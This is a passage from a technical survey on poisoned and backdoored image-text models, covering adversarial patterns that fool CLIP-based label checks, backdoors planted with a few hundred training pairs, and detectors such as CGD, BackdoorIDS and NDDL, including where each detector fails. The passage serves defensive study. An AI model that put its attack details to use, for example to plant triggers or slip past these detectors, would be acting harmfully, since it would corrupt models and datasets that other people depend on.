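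Even patterns made without a target class favoured certain classes. With one of them added, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images as rays and 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images as ships. A faint texture across the whole picture affected the model's answers more than the shape of the object did. People thought many of the patterns looked like buildings, but on photographs of food the model's most common answers were a cheese plate, a grilled cheese sandwich and cheesecake.

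The patterns also affected models that answer questions about images. BLIP-2, a successor to the BLIP model in the Eidolon test, lost 53.7% of its score on a standard set of such questions. LLaVA lost 31.5% and MiniGPT-4 lost 17.6%. Checking a label by asking a model a question instead of using a CLIP score can therefore reduce the weakness, but does not remove it.

### Which differences reduce transfer?

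Huang and colleagues found that changes calculated on ResNets, an older type of image encoder, worked poorly on vision transformers, but changes calculated on transformers did work on ResNets. A user who adds a ResNet to a transformer-based check may therefore gain less than they would expect from the difference in architecture.

Whether a change that works on one model also works on another depends partly on how the models combine images and text. Unlike CLIP, some models process the two together. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains that a change may stay effective on related models but weaken on another family because it exploited one way of matching images with text. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports that changes aimed at a chosen answer transferred notably better between models with similar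 vision encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and that results varied drastically between other models.

When the changes to an image are very small, they are much less likely to mislead models other than the one they were designed for. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (Fu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested each of four versions of CLIP on images altered to mislead the other three, with each pixel value changed by at most one step in 255. The models kept most of their accuracy. The transformers lost less than the ResNets, and one transformer lost no more than 20% on several datasets.

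Huang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but they allowed changes twelve times as large and used many models to make each pattern. A pattern based on one model removed 48.4% of accuracy on average, compared with 75.6% for one that drew on a pool of 64. So a checker with a different architecture offers some protection against weak changes made for one known model, but much less against stronger changes made with many public models. Keeping the checking model's name secret would not help much against those stronger changes either.

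### Encoders trained to resist

The main remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, which continues an encoder's training on images altered to mislead it. A method called TeCoA trains the encoder to give altered ImageNet images their correct class. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, which needs no labels. It trains the encoder to give an altered image nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one, so that the encoder keeps as much as possible of what CLIP had already learned. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) says that FARE reduces TeCoA's tendency to specialise in its training data, and proposes a successor that guides training with better text.

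Huang and colleagues tested a FARE encoder and a TeCoA encoder, each trained to resist pixel changes of up to 2/255. Their patterns could be six times as strong as that, but they removed only 13.4% of the FARE encoder's accuracy and 6.6% of the TeCoA encoder's.

The protection did not extend to other kinds of change. When the researchers replaced the faint pattern with a patch of unrestricted strength, both encoders lost about 96% of their accuracy. A trigger in a training image can also be conspicuous, and an image generator that redraws it is not limited to changes of two steps in 255. A robust encoder might therefore accept images like Eidolon's, but none of these studies tested this.

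Robust encoders also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. When Fu and colleagues trained one CLIP model to imitate another's answers on altered pictures, its accuracy on ordinary food photographs fell from 75% to 61%. A check that accepts a label only if it is the classifier's top class would then reject about 390 of every 1,000 correct labels, up from about 250. Fu and colleagues' full method avoids most of this loss by starting with a phase of slow learning, then repeatedly mixing the model from that phase back in during faster training. It seems safer to run an existing robust encoder beside an ordinary one than to use it alone, and to inspect the images on which the two disagree.

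Checking altered copies of an image is easier, since it needs no new model. A user can crop, resize or slightly blur each image and see whether the label still passes. An image that really shows a dog should still be classified as a dog in most copies, while a result that depends on exact pixel values may change. But resizing alone is not a reliable test. Huang and colleagues stretched their patterns from 224 pixels to the 364 that BLIP-2 uses, and the stretched patterns still lowered BLIP-2's score by more than half.

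Crops can also expose a stray word, if some of them leave it out. But the rule for combining the results has to be strict, because in Guo's experiment with zoomed crops, most of the wrong labels that a classifier had first rejected passed on at least one crop. Requiring a label to pass on most crops avoids this problem but causes more false alarms for small objects.

### Backgrounds that suggest a class

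CLIP learned from whole pictures, so it associates a class with the places where the class usually appears. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested whether CLIP could tell crabs from spiders. When the spiders were on a beach, CLIP was right only about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A check with these two classes would accept the label "crab" for about 58% of the pictures of spiders on a beach. Correcting for the background raised accuracy to 90%, so CLIP could recognise the spiders but gave the beach more weight.

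That example uses an especially misleading combination, and average effects are smaller. In *PUG* (2023), which uses realistic computer-generated scenes, the best CLIP-type model identified a single object 94% of the time on a plain salt flat and 78% across all backgrounds. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) found that varying only the background reduced accuracy from 31.9% to 26.8% for a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, and from 30.1% to 23.6% for OpenAI's CLIP. Unusual poses reduced both models' accuracy to about 16%.

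Generated images may make the problem worse, because the generator tends to supply the expected setting. *ObjectCompose* (2024) replaced the backgrounds of photographs with generated ones. Most replacements made CLIP less accurate, but backgrounds generated from the class name made it more accurate. The researchers suggest this is because the image generator used CLIP's text encoder. The objects in that experiment were real, so these backgrounds favored the correct label. If a generator draws a convincing beach and a badly formed crab, the beach could get the picture accepted as a crab.

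A user who wrote the prompts knows what background to expect and can include it in the check. *PerceptionCLIP* (2023) found that naming the correct background in the text made CLIP rely less on the background and more on the object. The check would compare "a photo of a crab on a beach" with "a photo of a spider on a beach". Both texts match the beach, so the animal has more influence on the result. The text for every class has to name the background, because naming it only for the expected class would make the error more likely.

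### Why several checkers can fail together

Models have different weaknesses, so a user might run several and compare their results. This helps less if the models miss the same images. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of the wrong labels and reject 10% of the correct ones.

| Rule | How the errors fall | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must accept | independently | 0.1% | 27.1% |
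| Two of three must accept | independently | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Either rule | always on the same images | 10% | 10% |

If the errors are independent, the chance that all three checkers miss a wrong label is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Of 500 mislabelled images, an average of 0.5 would pass. If the three always fail together, 50 would pass, the same number as with one checker.

Real checkers fall somewhere in between, and even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose that all three models miss the same 5% of wrong labels, and that their other misses are independent. If each model misses 10% in total, just over 5% of the wrong labels get past all three, about fifty times as many as under full independence. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 5%.

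Models with different names can fail in the same way because they share a component. For example, the LLaVA models use a version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP models on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds and found that most classes that depended strongly on their background did so in every model. The models could still differ sharply on a single class, and accuracy on one class dropped by 80% with one model and 20% with another.

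A better combination would include an OpenCLIP model with its text-reading heads switched off, a question-answering model with an unrelated vision encoder, and an ordinary classifier trained on trusted photographs, if the user has any. The user can then test whether the three models' errors overlap. If three independent checkers each miss 20 of 200 images known to have wrong labels, the chance that all three miss at least one image in common is about 18%. If all three miss the same five images, the 0.1% estimate is far too low.

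A test on accidental errors can overstate the protection against deliberate ones. Models that rarely fail together on ordinary images may fail together on poisoned ones, because an attacker who fits a pattern to many models at once is looking for features that all of them respond to.

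## Can the checking model itself be compromised?

Researchers have repeatedly planted backdoors in CLIP-type models, and one model released through OpenCLIP seems to have acquired one by accident. These models learn from web data that few people have looked at, and a small number of bad image-text pairs can be enough to create a backdoor. A label check that uses a backdoored model would accept one particular label on almost any image that contains the backdoor's trigger.

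### A few hundred pairs among millions

Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to study this kind of attack, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned images from the web, after adding images that contained a trigger and had captions about the target class. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. Accuracy on ordinary images did not drop significantly.

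Making the model misclassify a single chosen picture took far fewer pairs. With three poisoned pairs among three million, the model put the picture in the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000 ImageNet classes, 40% of the time. This attack matters less for a label check because it lets through only one image, whereas a backdoor affects every image with the trigger.

It is unclear how many poisoned image-caption pairs an attacker would need in a much larger dataset. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to the three million in Conceptual Captions, and the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened once the dataset reached two million. LAION-2B is nearly 800 times the size of Conceptual Captions, so 300 pairs may well be too few. If the attack depends on the share of poisoned pairs, matching 300 in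 three million (0.01%) would take 232,000 pairs in LAION-2B. Larger models were easier to backdoor, but the largest in the experiment had only about 30 million parameters.

### Why poisoned images stand out

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoned images can be located in the training data because they have unusually sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP's vector space.

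The vector of an ordinary dog picture has those of many other dog pictures nearby. A poisoned picture's vector depends largely on the trigger, which hardly any other image contains, so it lies away from the rest. Poisoned images are close to each other, however. In the models of Carlini and Terzis, two images with the trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images. A search through all three million images might therefore find the other 299 poisoned ones close to any poisoned image, which would then not look isolated. But a random sample of 2,000 images would contain only 0.2 poisoned ones on average, so a poisoned image compared with that sample would usually have only distant neighbours.

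Local outlier detectors turn this into a score. Let r_k(x) be the distance from image x to its k-th nearest neighbour. A simple version of the score is

score(x) = (1/k) · sum_o r_k(x) / r_k(o)

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of x. If x has to reach out to a distance of 0.6 to find k neighbours, and each of those neighbours finds its own within 0.3, the score is 2. An image in a region as crowded as its surroundings scores about 1. Dividing by the neighbours' distances protects rare but harmless subjects: photographs of an uncommon orchid may be far from each other, but they are all about equally far apart, so their scores stay near 1. The researchers also used a variant called DAO, which adjusts each ratio for the number of directions in which the data vary locally.

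These detectors found the poisoned images easily, while existing methods for detecting backdoor samples failed. Cleaning Conceptual Captions took less than 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. Removing the highest-scoring 1% would discard about 30,000 images, of which at most 300 would be poisoned in an attack on the scale of Carlini and Terzis's. Losing the harmless images matters little when web images are plentiful.

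The detector needs the training images and a CLIP model trained on them, so it is most useful to whoever trains the checking model. A user can run it only if the training data is public.

### The birthday cake

Huang, Erfani and colleagues also ran their detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poisoned pairs. Some of the highest-scoring images were useless, such as notices that a picture was no longer available, still paired with the original caption. Others were 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These cake pictures made up about 0.03% of the dataset, and there were more than twice as many of them as the poisoned pairs Carlini and Terzis had needed.

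The researchers suspected that this repetition had accidentally created a backdoor. To test this, they started from a cake image and searched for a pattern that would make a model assign other pictures to the cake caption. They ran the search separately for two models and repeated it for a control class.

| Model | Success of the cake pattern | Success of the control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own CLIP, trained on Conceptual Captions | 92.38% | 45.37% |
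| A ResNet-50 released through OpenCLIP, trained on CC12M | 98.92% | 13.09% |

CC12M is a larger dataset in the Conceptual Captions series. The evidence is much stronger for the OpenCLIP model. On the researchers' own model, the search found a pattern that worked almost half the time even for the control class, so part of the 92% may come from the search rather than the repeated cakes. The patterns were calculated separately for each model, so the percentages do not show that one pattern works on both, or that an ordinary photograph of a cake would have the same effect.

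The finding also doesn't extend to OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, which are more commonly used for label checks. But it shows that a model can learn a false association strong enough to act as a backdoor even if nobody has attacked its dataset.

None of these studies reports a deliberate compromise of a widely used checking model. Researchers made the backdoored models, and the cake images seem to be an accident. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor doesn't reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary images and few people have looked for one.

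### What a backdoored checker accepts

Suppose the checking model has a backdoor whose target class is "cat". The table compares it with a clean model that the trigger does not affect.

| Image and label | Clean checker | Checker with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| A dog labelled "cat", without the trigger | reject | reject |
| A dog labelled "cat", with the trigger | reject | accept |
| A dog labelled "dog", with the trigger | accept | reject |
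| A cat labelled "cat", with or without the trigger | accept | accept |

A stricter threshold would not help. In the earlier example of a clear dog picture, the cosine for cat was 0.27. If the trigger raises it to 0.37, the probability of cat becomes 99.9%. The user would see a confident approval and no borderline result to inspect.

The backdoor helps an attacker only if the images in the dataset contain the same trigger. If poisoned images contained a different trigger, the checker would reject wrong labels as usual. The main danger is therefore an attacker who controls both the checking model and a source of images, or who knows of a backdoor already in a popular model.

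Eidolon did not need a compromised checker, but it had to fit its trigger to a clean model. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose a simple pattern in advance and train the model to respond to it. Replacing a backdoored checker with a model trained on clean data removes that backdoor, but an image built to fool one clean model may also fool its replacement, as Eidolon's images fooled BLIP. It can be hard to tell a planted trigger from one that works on a clean model. A search for triggers can also turn up patterns that nobody planted, as the 45% for the control class shows.

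Visual question answering models can also be compromised. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a version of LLaVA with a compromised CLIP encoder and an unaltered language model. The model's captions mentioned the object the attacker had chosen for 99% of the pictures with the trigger.

### Choosing a checking model

A user should prefer a model whose training data is public and documented. Several of the existing scans for backdoored encoders need that data, so nobody outside OpenAI can run them on the original CLIP. Outsiders could scan an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B. At the speed reported for Conceptual Captions, this would take four A100s about eight days, plus the time to download the images. Public data is not necessarily clean. The birthday cakes were in a public dataset for years, but outsiders could find them only because the dataset was public.

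Someone who uploads a fine-tuned copy of a well-known model can also add a backdoor, even if the original training data was clean, so downloading the weights from the original publisher is safer.

A model that passes a backdoor test on one task can still be compromised on another. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) reproduced five published attacks on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. Three of the resulting models classified almost every image with the trigger as the target class. When the same three models were used to match images with texts in a search task, the attacks' success rate was 0.01%. A user who tested such a model only on search would conclude that it was clean, then use it to check labels, a task on which the backdoor works.

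Xiang, Yang and Jiang also swapped encoders between each of these three models and a clean one. With the compromised image encoder and a clean text encoder, the attacks still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. With a clean image encoder and the compromised text encoder, the success rate was about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The backdoor is in the image encoder, so rewording the class prompts is unlikely to protect a label check against these attacks.

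Comparing the results of two models can expose a backdoor if they were trained on different data. Using different architectures is not enough, since a ResNet and a vision transformer trained on the same poisoned pairs could both learn the trigger. Web datasets also overlap, so a model trained on another web collection could have the same backdoor. A second model can still limit the damage. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), a backdoored CLIP did not pass its backdoor to the classifier it was helping to clean.

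Two clean models will disagree on many images, so the number of disagreements is weak evidence of a backdoor. A user can look instead for a class in which one model accepts many labels that the other rejects, and then for a pattern that those images share. If the user finds one, they can paste it onto unrelated images and run the check again. A clean model's outputs should mostly stay the same, while a backdoored model will switch to the suspicious class.

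### Scanning the whole model

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such a pattern. For each class on a list, it looks for one faint pattern that makes the model assign unrelated images to that class, then measures how often the pattern works and how easily the search found it. In a clean model, the results should be broadly similar across classes. The method reports a backdoor if one class is easier to reach than the others by at least two standard deviations on a score that combines both measures.

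The researchers tested 50 models, of which 40 had a backdoor, and the method judged 47 correctly. It missed two backdoors and raised one false alarm. All three errors occurred on datasets where the classes are hard to tell apart, such as types of aircraft. A scan of 50 classes needs 1,000 unlabelled images and less than an hour on one A100.

These 50 models differed somewhat from those a label check uses. Their CLIP encoders were untouched, and the backdoor was in a small added network that adapts the text prompts to each image. Jindal and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with three different triggers, and the scan gave the right answer each time, but that is a small sample. The scan raised a false alarm on one of ten clean models, so the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If compromised checkers are rare, most alarms will be false, so a positive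 result is a reason to try another model but doesn't prove an attack.

The scan also has to include the class that the backdoor targets. A user would naturally scan the classes in their own dataset, which is enough for most label checks because a backdoor that targets a class outside the dataset can't directly get a label approved.

### Looking for triggers one image at a time

*BackdoorIDS* instead examines each image as it goes through the encoder. It divides the image into a grid of 256 squares and covers them one after another in random order until three quarters are hidden. After each step, it computes the image's vector.

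With an ordinary image, the vector changes gradually as more of the image is covered. With a triggered image in a backdoored encoder, the vector hardly changes at first, because it depends almost entirely on the trigger. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the encoder responds to the rest of the image and the vector changes sharply. The method groups the vectors by distance and flags the image if they form more than one cluster. It needs no training data, clean reference images or knowledge of the trigger.

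Across five compromised encoders, *BackdoorIDS* caught 82.75% to 97% of the images with a trigger but also flagged 17.38% to 28.38% of the ordinary ones. On a CLIP vision transformer, a coarser grid of 64 squares reduced the false alarm rate from 25.76% to 6.67% but also lowered the detection rate from 95.84% to 86.4%. The table applies both results to a synthetic dataset of 10,000 images, 500 of which contain the trigger.

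| Grid | Triggered images removed | Ordinary images removed | Triggered images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 squares | 479 | 2,447 | 21 of 7,074 (0.3%) |
| 64 squares | 432 | 634 | 68 of 8,934 (0.8%) |

The coarser grid keeps about 1,800 more good images but leaves more than three times as many triggered ones. In the Eidolon experiments, a trigger in 0.5% of the generated images gave an ASR of about 50%, so the 68 remaining images could still be dangerous if this trigger is as easy to learn. The rates come from tests on photographs, and generated images may behave differently.

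The method takes about 0.2 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, so checking 10,000 images would take a little over half an hour, and checking two million would take nearly five days. On the CLIP vision transformer, it stopped recognising triggered images when the JPEG quality was below 40, so a user should run it before compressing the dataset. Huang, Li and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works and designs the trigger to fade gradually.

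*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) detects images that contain a backdoor trigger by changing the text instead of the picture. It compares each image with two very different sets of class descriptions. An ordinary image's scores change considerably between the two sets, but a triggered image's scores barely change, because the trigger affects them more than the details of the descriptions do.

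Both methods look for triggers that the checking model has learned to respond to. If the checker is clean and the images contain a trigger meant only for the downstream classifier, the checker's vectors for those images may change as smoothly as they do for any other image. An image can therefore pass *BackdoorIDS* and still poison the classifier trained on it.

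## Which further checks find what the label check misses?

A checking model that has never learned a trigger may not react to it, but a classifier trained on the poisoned images probably will. An auditor can therefore look for traces of the trigger in that classifier, as well as in the whole dataset and the generator. Each search finds only some kinds of poisoning.

### Comparing CLIP with the suspect classifier

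*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* describes a method called CGD, which adds a second measurement to the label check. The user first trains a classifier on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way, and keeps a copy from early in training, after five passes through the data. This copy and an OpenCLIP model then each score every image by the cross-entropy of its label:

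S = −log p(label | image)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the label. The score is 0.05 when p is 95% and 3.0 when p is 5%.

A high score from CLIP suggests a wrong label, as in any label check with a probability threshold. An unusually low score from the suspect classifier suggests a trigger. After five passes through the training data, the classifier is still unsure about many ordinary dogs, but it may already have learned to associate the trigger with "dog", because the trigger looks much the same in every image. If a typical dog gets a probability of 70% and a dog with the trigger gets 99.9%, their scores are 0.36 and 0.001. A fully trained classifier would be less useful for this check because it is confident about most of its training images.

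CGD converts both sets of scores to ranks, so that the same cut-offs suit different datasets. It treats an image as suspicious if its CLIP score is in the highest 10% or its classifier score is in the lowest 10%. It treats an image as clean if it is outside both the highest 20% for CLIP and the lowest 20% for the classifier, and it leaves out the rest. In a dataset of 10,000 images, this gives between 1,000 and 2,000 suspicious images and between 6,000 and 8,000 clean ones, depending on how much the two rankings overlap.

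The classifier then trains a little longer. It keeps learning the labels of the clean images, while for the suspicious ones the training pushes it away from the stored label and towards CLIP's probabilities. Without CLIP's guidance, the average attack success rate (ASR) after this step was 53.5%, compared with 0.1% for the full method.

Because the cut-offs are fixed shares, CGD marks at least 1,000 images as suspicious in any dataset of 10,000, including a clean one. It can repair a classifier, but the user can't tell from its output whether anyone attacked the data.

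The researchers compared CGD with eight other defences on CIFAR-10. The table shows two of these. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) looks for images that the classifier learns unusually fast, and DBD starts by learning from the images without their labels. Each entry gives the lowest and highest ASR in a group of attacks.

| Defence | Wrong label, with trigger (six attacks) | Right label, with trigger (three attacks) | Wrong label, unaltered image (two attacks) |
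|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8–99.8% | 93.9–98.4% | 99.2–100% |
| ABL | 1.1–99.8% | 0.4–5.2% | 99.6–100% |
| DBD | 0.0–100% | 57.8–98.3% | 1.6–6.9% |
| CGD | 0.0–0.7% | 0.0–0.1% | 0.0–0.5% |

DBD treats the labels as unreliable, which doesn't help when they are right. ABL looks for images that are easy to learn, so it fails when the attacker has changed only labels, because the classifier doesn't learn those images any faster. CGD uses both kinds of evidence and did well in every column. Training the classifier took about 17 minutes, and CGD then took less than three more.

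The last column includes the label-changing attack by Xu and colleagues, and a zero-shot check seemed promising against it. CGD reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.0%. But 5% of the images in this test had false labels, and the attack can succeed with 0.1%, so the result doesn't show whether CGD would find 50 false labels among 50,000 images.

### How good does CLIP have to be?

In a broader test, the researchers ran one correct-label attack and two wrong-label attacks on each of 17 datasets. After CGD, the ASR was at most 1% in 40 of the 51 cases and above 5% in eight. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 4.2 percentage points and often rose. The researchers don't give the ASRs before the defence for this test, so some of the attacks may have been weak from the start. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, correct-label attacks had an average ASR of only 38.3% with no defence.

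CGD failed completely against one wrong-label attack on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The attack still had an ASR of 100%. CLIP recognised only 13.4% of the digits, hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing, so its scores could not separate right labels from wrong ones. The suspect classifier's scores still helped against the other two attacks on SVHN, which ended with ASRs of 0.1% and 8.6%.

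Low accuracy alone does not explain this failure. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, CLIP was right 17.2% of the time, yet CGD reduced the same attack to 0.0%. With 211 classes, 17.2% is about 36 times the rate of guessing. On SVHN, CLIP was only 1.3 times as good as guessing.

An experiment with a deliberately weakened CLIP fits this explanation. The researchers added random noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy was 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on TinyImageNet, and CGD still kept every ASR at or below 5%. Those accuracies are about 12 and 15 times chance, because the datasets have 100 and 200 classes. A user can test a checking model by comparing its accuracy with chance on a few hundred images whose labels they trust. This is especially important for specialised datasets with few classes.

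The earlier result that a backdoored CLIP did not pass its backdoor on to the classifier comes from three versions of one experiment. CLIP's backdoor used a different trigger from the dataset's, the same trigger with a different target class, or the same trigger and target class. The ASR was at most 0.6% for both CLIP's trigger and the dataset's in all three versions. The last version is the most dangerous for a label check, but CGD still worked because the trigger was a simple fixed pattern, which the suspect classifier learned quickly enough to reveal it. A less obvious trigger might defeat both measurements, as one did on SVHN when CLIP's scores were useless.

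Attackers who know about CGD can try to avoid one of its measurements. The researchers made correct-label triggers fainter and less consistent so that the classifier would learn them more slowly. After CGD, the ASRs were 1.0% to 2.4%. Many of the weaker triggers escaped detection, but the strongest ones did not. The researchers also tested images that mixed two classes and carried the label of a third. CLIP did not clearly favor either visible class, but it gave the false label a low probability, and the ASR ended at 1.2% or less. An independent team might find a better way around the method.

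None of the datasets in these experiments came from a text-to-image model, and the researchers added the triggers themselves. A generator draws its trigger slightly differently each time, which could slow the classifier's learning and make its confidence less informative. Eidolon's trigger is meant to raise the probability that CLIP gives to the wrong label, which would make CLIP's cross-entropy low instead of high. CGD would then depend mostly on the suspect classifier. That might well be enough, since classifiers learned Eidolon's trigger very reliably, but the CGD study did not test this attack.

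The fixed 10% cut-off could also cause problems when a whole class contains the trigger. In a dataset with ten equal classes and no real photographs, the triggered class makes up 10% of the images, and all of them might be suspicious. If that class is dogs, CGD would have no clean dog images left to learn from. Adding real photographs of dogs, or images of dogs from another generator, should help.

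### Detectors that learn from the dataset

A zero-shot model can be too weak for a specialised dataset, so *MISF* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector for each dataset. In the experiments, ChatGPT wrote ten prompts per class and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 50 images for each prompt. The detector, a ResNet-50, was trained on these 500 images per class and a small set of verified photographs. It then kept every image in the suspect dataset whose label matched its prediction, if the prediction was confident enough.

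The measure of certainty is Gini impurity:

G = 1 − sum_k p_k²

where p_k is the probability of class k. G is 0 when one class gets all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. With a cut-off of 0.5, an image with 60% for "dog" and 40% for "cat" passes, because its G is 0.48. An image with 60% for "dog" and 10% for each of four other classes has a G of 0.60 and fails, even though "dog" has a much larger lead. The measure is therefore rather lenient towards images with a single strong rival, which are the ones most likely to have a label from a similar class.

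After each round, the detector trains on the images it just accepted and rechecks the dataset. It stops when its predictions have become less certain for more than half of the images it accepted earlier.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on satellite scenes and pet breeds with 20% of the labels wrong. It caught 98.1% to 99.4% of the wrong labels and flagged 6.2% to 7.1% of the correct ones. When the wrong labels followed a regular pattern and made up 40% of the dataset, it caught about 98% of them, compared with 55% to 58% for an earlier method called Cola.

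For comparison, they also used BLIP, the model that judged the labels in the Eidolon test, as a zero-shot classifier. At the 20% error rate, BLIP caught 94.5% to 98.9% of the wrong labels but also flagged half of the correct ones. That share stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50% on both datasets and at both error rates. This is strangely uniform for pictures as different as airports and cats. The exact figure may not apply elsewhere, but BLIP will probably raise many false alarms on specialised classes.

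MISF does not cover correct-label poisoning. Chen and colleagues define a poisoned image as one that contains a trigger and has a deliberately changed label. Like a label check, the detector will probably keep an image of a dog that contains a trigger but is correctly labeled "dog". It then trains on the images it keeps and could learn the trigger, which would make it even more confident about such images in the next round.

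The method's detector learns from pictures made by Stable Diffusion, which is a risk when the dataset being checked is also generated. If the same compromised generator made both, the detector may treat the generator's trigger as a normal part of the class. The detector's pictures should come from a different model than the dataset, preferably one from a different publisher.

### Detectors that look for a hidden group

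Older detectors examine the vectors that a trained classifier computes for the images in each class. Spectral signatures (2018) subtracts the class average from each vector, finds the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most, and flags the images that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering (also 2018) divides a class into groups and checks whether they are clearly separate. Both could in principle find a correct-label trigger, because neither depends on whether the label is right.

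They do need a contrast between images with and without the trigger. If 200 of 1,000 dogs contain the trigger, those 200 may form a separate group. If all 1,000 contain it, as they might in pictures from Lu and colleagues' compromised generator, there is only one group to find. Local outlier detection has the same difficulty when there are so many triggered images that they become each other's neighbours. A user can restore the contrast by adding pictures of dogs from another source.

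DataElixir changes the training images instead of removing any. It redraws them with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion, to try to erase the trigger. Xiang and colleagues tested it on three datasets against InvLBA, their invisible attack that uses correct labels.

| Dataset | ASR without DataElixir | ASR with DataElixir |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 sample | 98.27% | 78.28% |
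| ImageNet sample, ten classes | 72.44% | 51.20% |
| CelebA sample (faces) | 97.56% | 81.50% |

The redrawing reduced the attack success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points, which left a serious backdoor in every case. It may have done so little because Xiang and colleagues had made their triggered images with Stable Diffusion, so the trigger had already survived one round of processing by a diffusion model. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested CGD, MISF or any other data cleaner that uses a vision-language model.

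### Scanning the generator

If the backdoor is in the generator, a user could try to find it before making 10,000 images. Most published scans assume that the generator behaves normally until a particular word, character or phrase appears in the prompt.

The simplest defence is to change the prompt slightly. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced some words with synonyms or translations, swapped foreign characters for the Latin letters they resemble, and made small random spelling changes. The altered prompt may not trigger a backdoor that depends on exact text.

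They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three attacks and two triggers for each. Here the ASR was the share of generated images that CLIP assigned to the attacker's chosen subject. The defence lowered the ASR from 99% or 100% in every case to 0% for two of the attacks, and to 28% and 30% for the two triggers of the third.

Someone making training data must apply this defence carefully, because the prompt also supplies the label. Replacing "crane" with a synonym may turn the bird into a machine. Changing only the other words in the prompt is safer but will miss a trigger in the class name. The defence might work against Eidolon, which also depends on words in the prompt, but Chew and colleagues did not test it on an attack of that kind. A random change could also introduce a word that activates the attack.

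Other methods examine what happens inside the generator. NaviT2I, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, measures how much each word of the prompt changes the activity of the generator's neurons, and treats a word with an abnormal effect as suspicious. A newer method, NDDL, learns what normal image generation looks like and reports deviations from it (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*).

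A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it in steps, of which there were 50 in these experiments. At each step, NDDL records a short numerical summary of three things: how strongly the words influence parts of the picture, the unfinished picture itself, and the noise that the model wants to remove next. A small predictor learns from harmless prompts how this summary normally changes from one step to the next. For a new prompt, the error at step t is

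E_t = |r_(t+1) − r̂_(t+1)|² / d

where r is the observed summary, r̂ is the predicted one, and d is the number of values it contains. NDDL averages the error over short windows of five steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Averaging over all 50 steps would dilute a brief disturbance. The middle of the process was the most informative part, probably because the trigger has little visible effect at the beginning and normal images vary a good deal towards the end.

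Li and colleagues tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with 1,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 that contained a trigger. NDDL classified 96.8% to 99.0% of the prompts correctly, and NaviT2I 79.8% to 96.3%. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, tested with one attack, NDDL classified 91.2% correctly and NaviT2I 83.8%. In a test with one attack, the three summaries together gave 99% accuracy, while none gave more than 63.5% alone.

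NDDL can also identify the suspicious words. It replaces each word in turn with a neutral one and checks whether the score drops. It identified one-word triggers exactly in 98.8% of prompts and whole-sentence triggers in 89.2%.

As with rare labelling errors, false alarms add up when few prompts contain a trigger. Suppose a scan correctly classifies 98% of harmless prompts and 98% of triggered ones. If 500 of 10,000 prompts contain a trigger, the scan flags 490 of them and 190 harmless ones. If the generator has no backdoor, the scan still flags 200 prompts. A few hundred flagged prompts therefore don't prove that there is a backdoor, but a single word that appears in most of them would be strong evidence.

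NDDL needs access to the generator's internal values, so it doesn't work on a model the user can reach only through a website. UFID, which compares only the finished images, was right for 52.7% to 71.5% of prompts in the same tests, where guessing would give 50%.

None of these scans is suited to finding a generator that adds a trigger whenever someone asks for the target class, so a clean result doesn't rule one out. In the attack by Lu and colleagues, the prompt contains only an ordinary class name such as "golf ball", and rewording the rest of the prompt doesn't change the association between that name and the trigger. Every golf ball prompt would show NDDL the same behaviour, and if its harmless training prompts included golf balls, it would learn the backdoor as normal. The generator that Pan and colleagues trained on poisoned images of garbage trucks also produced triggers from an ordinary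 prompt.

### Repairing the trained classifier

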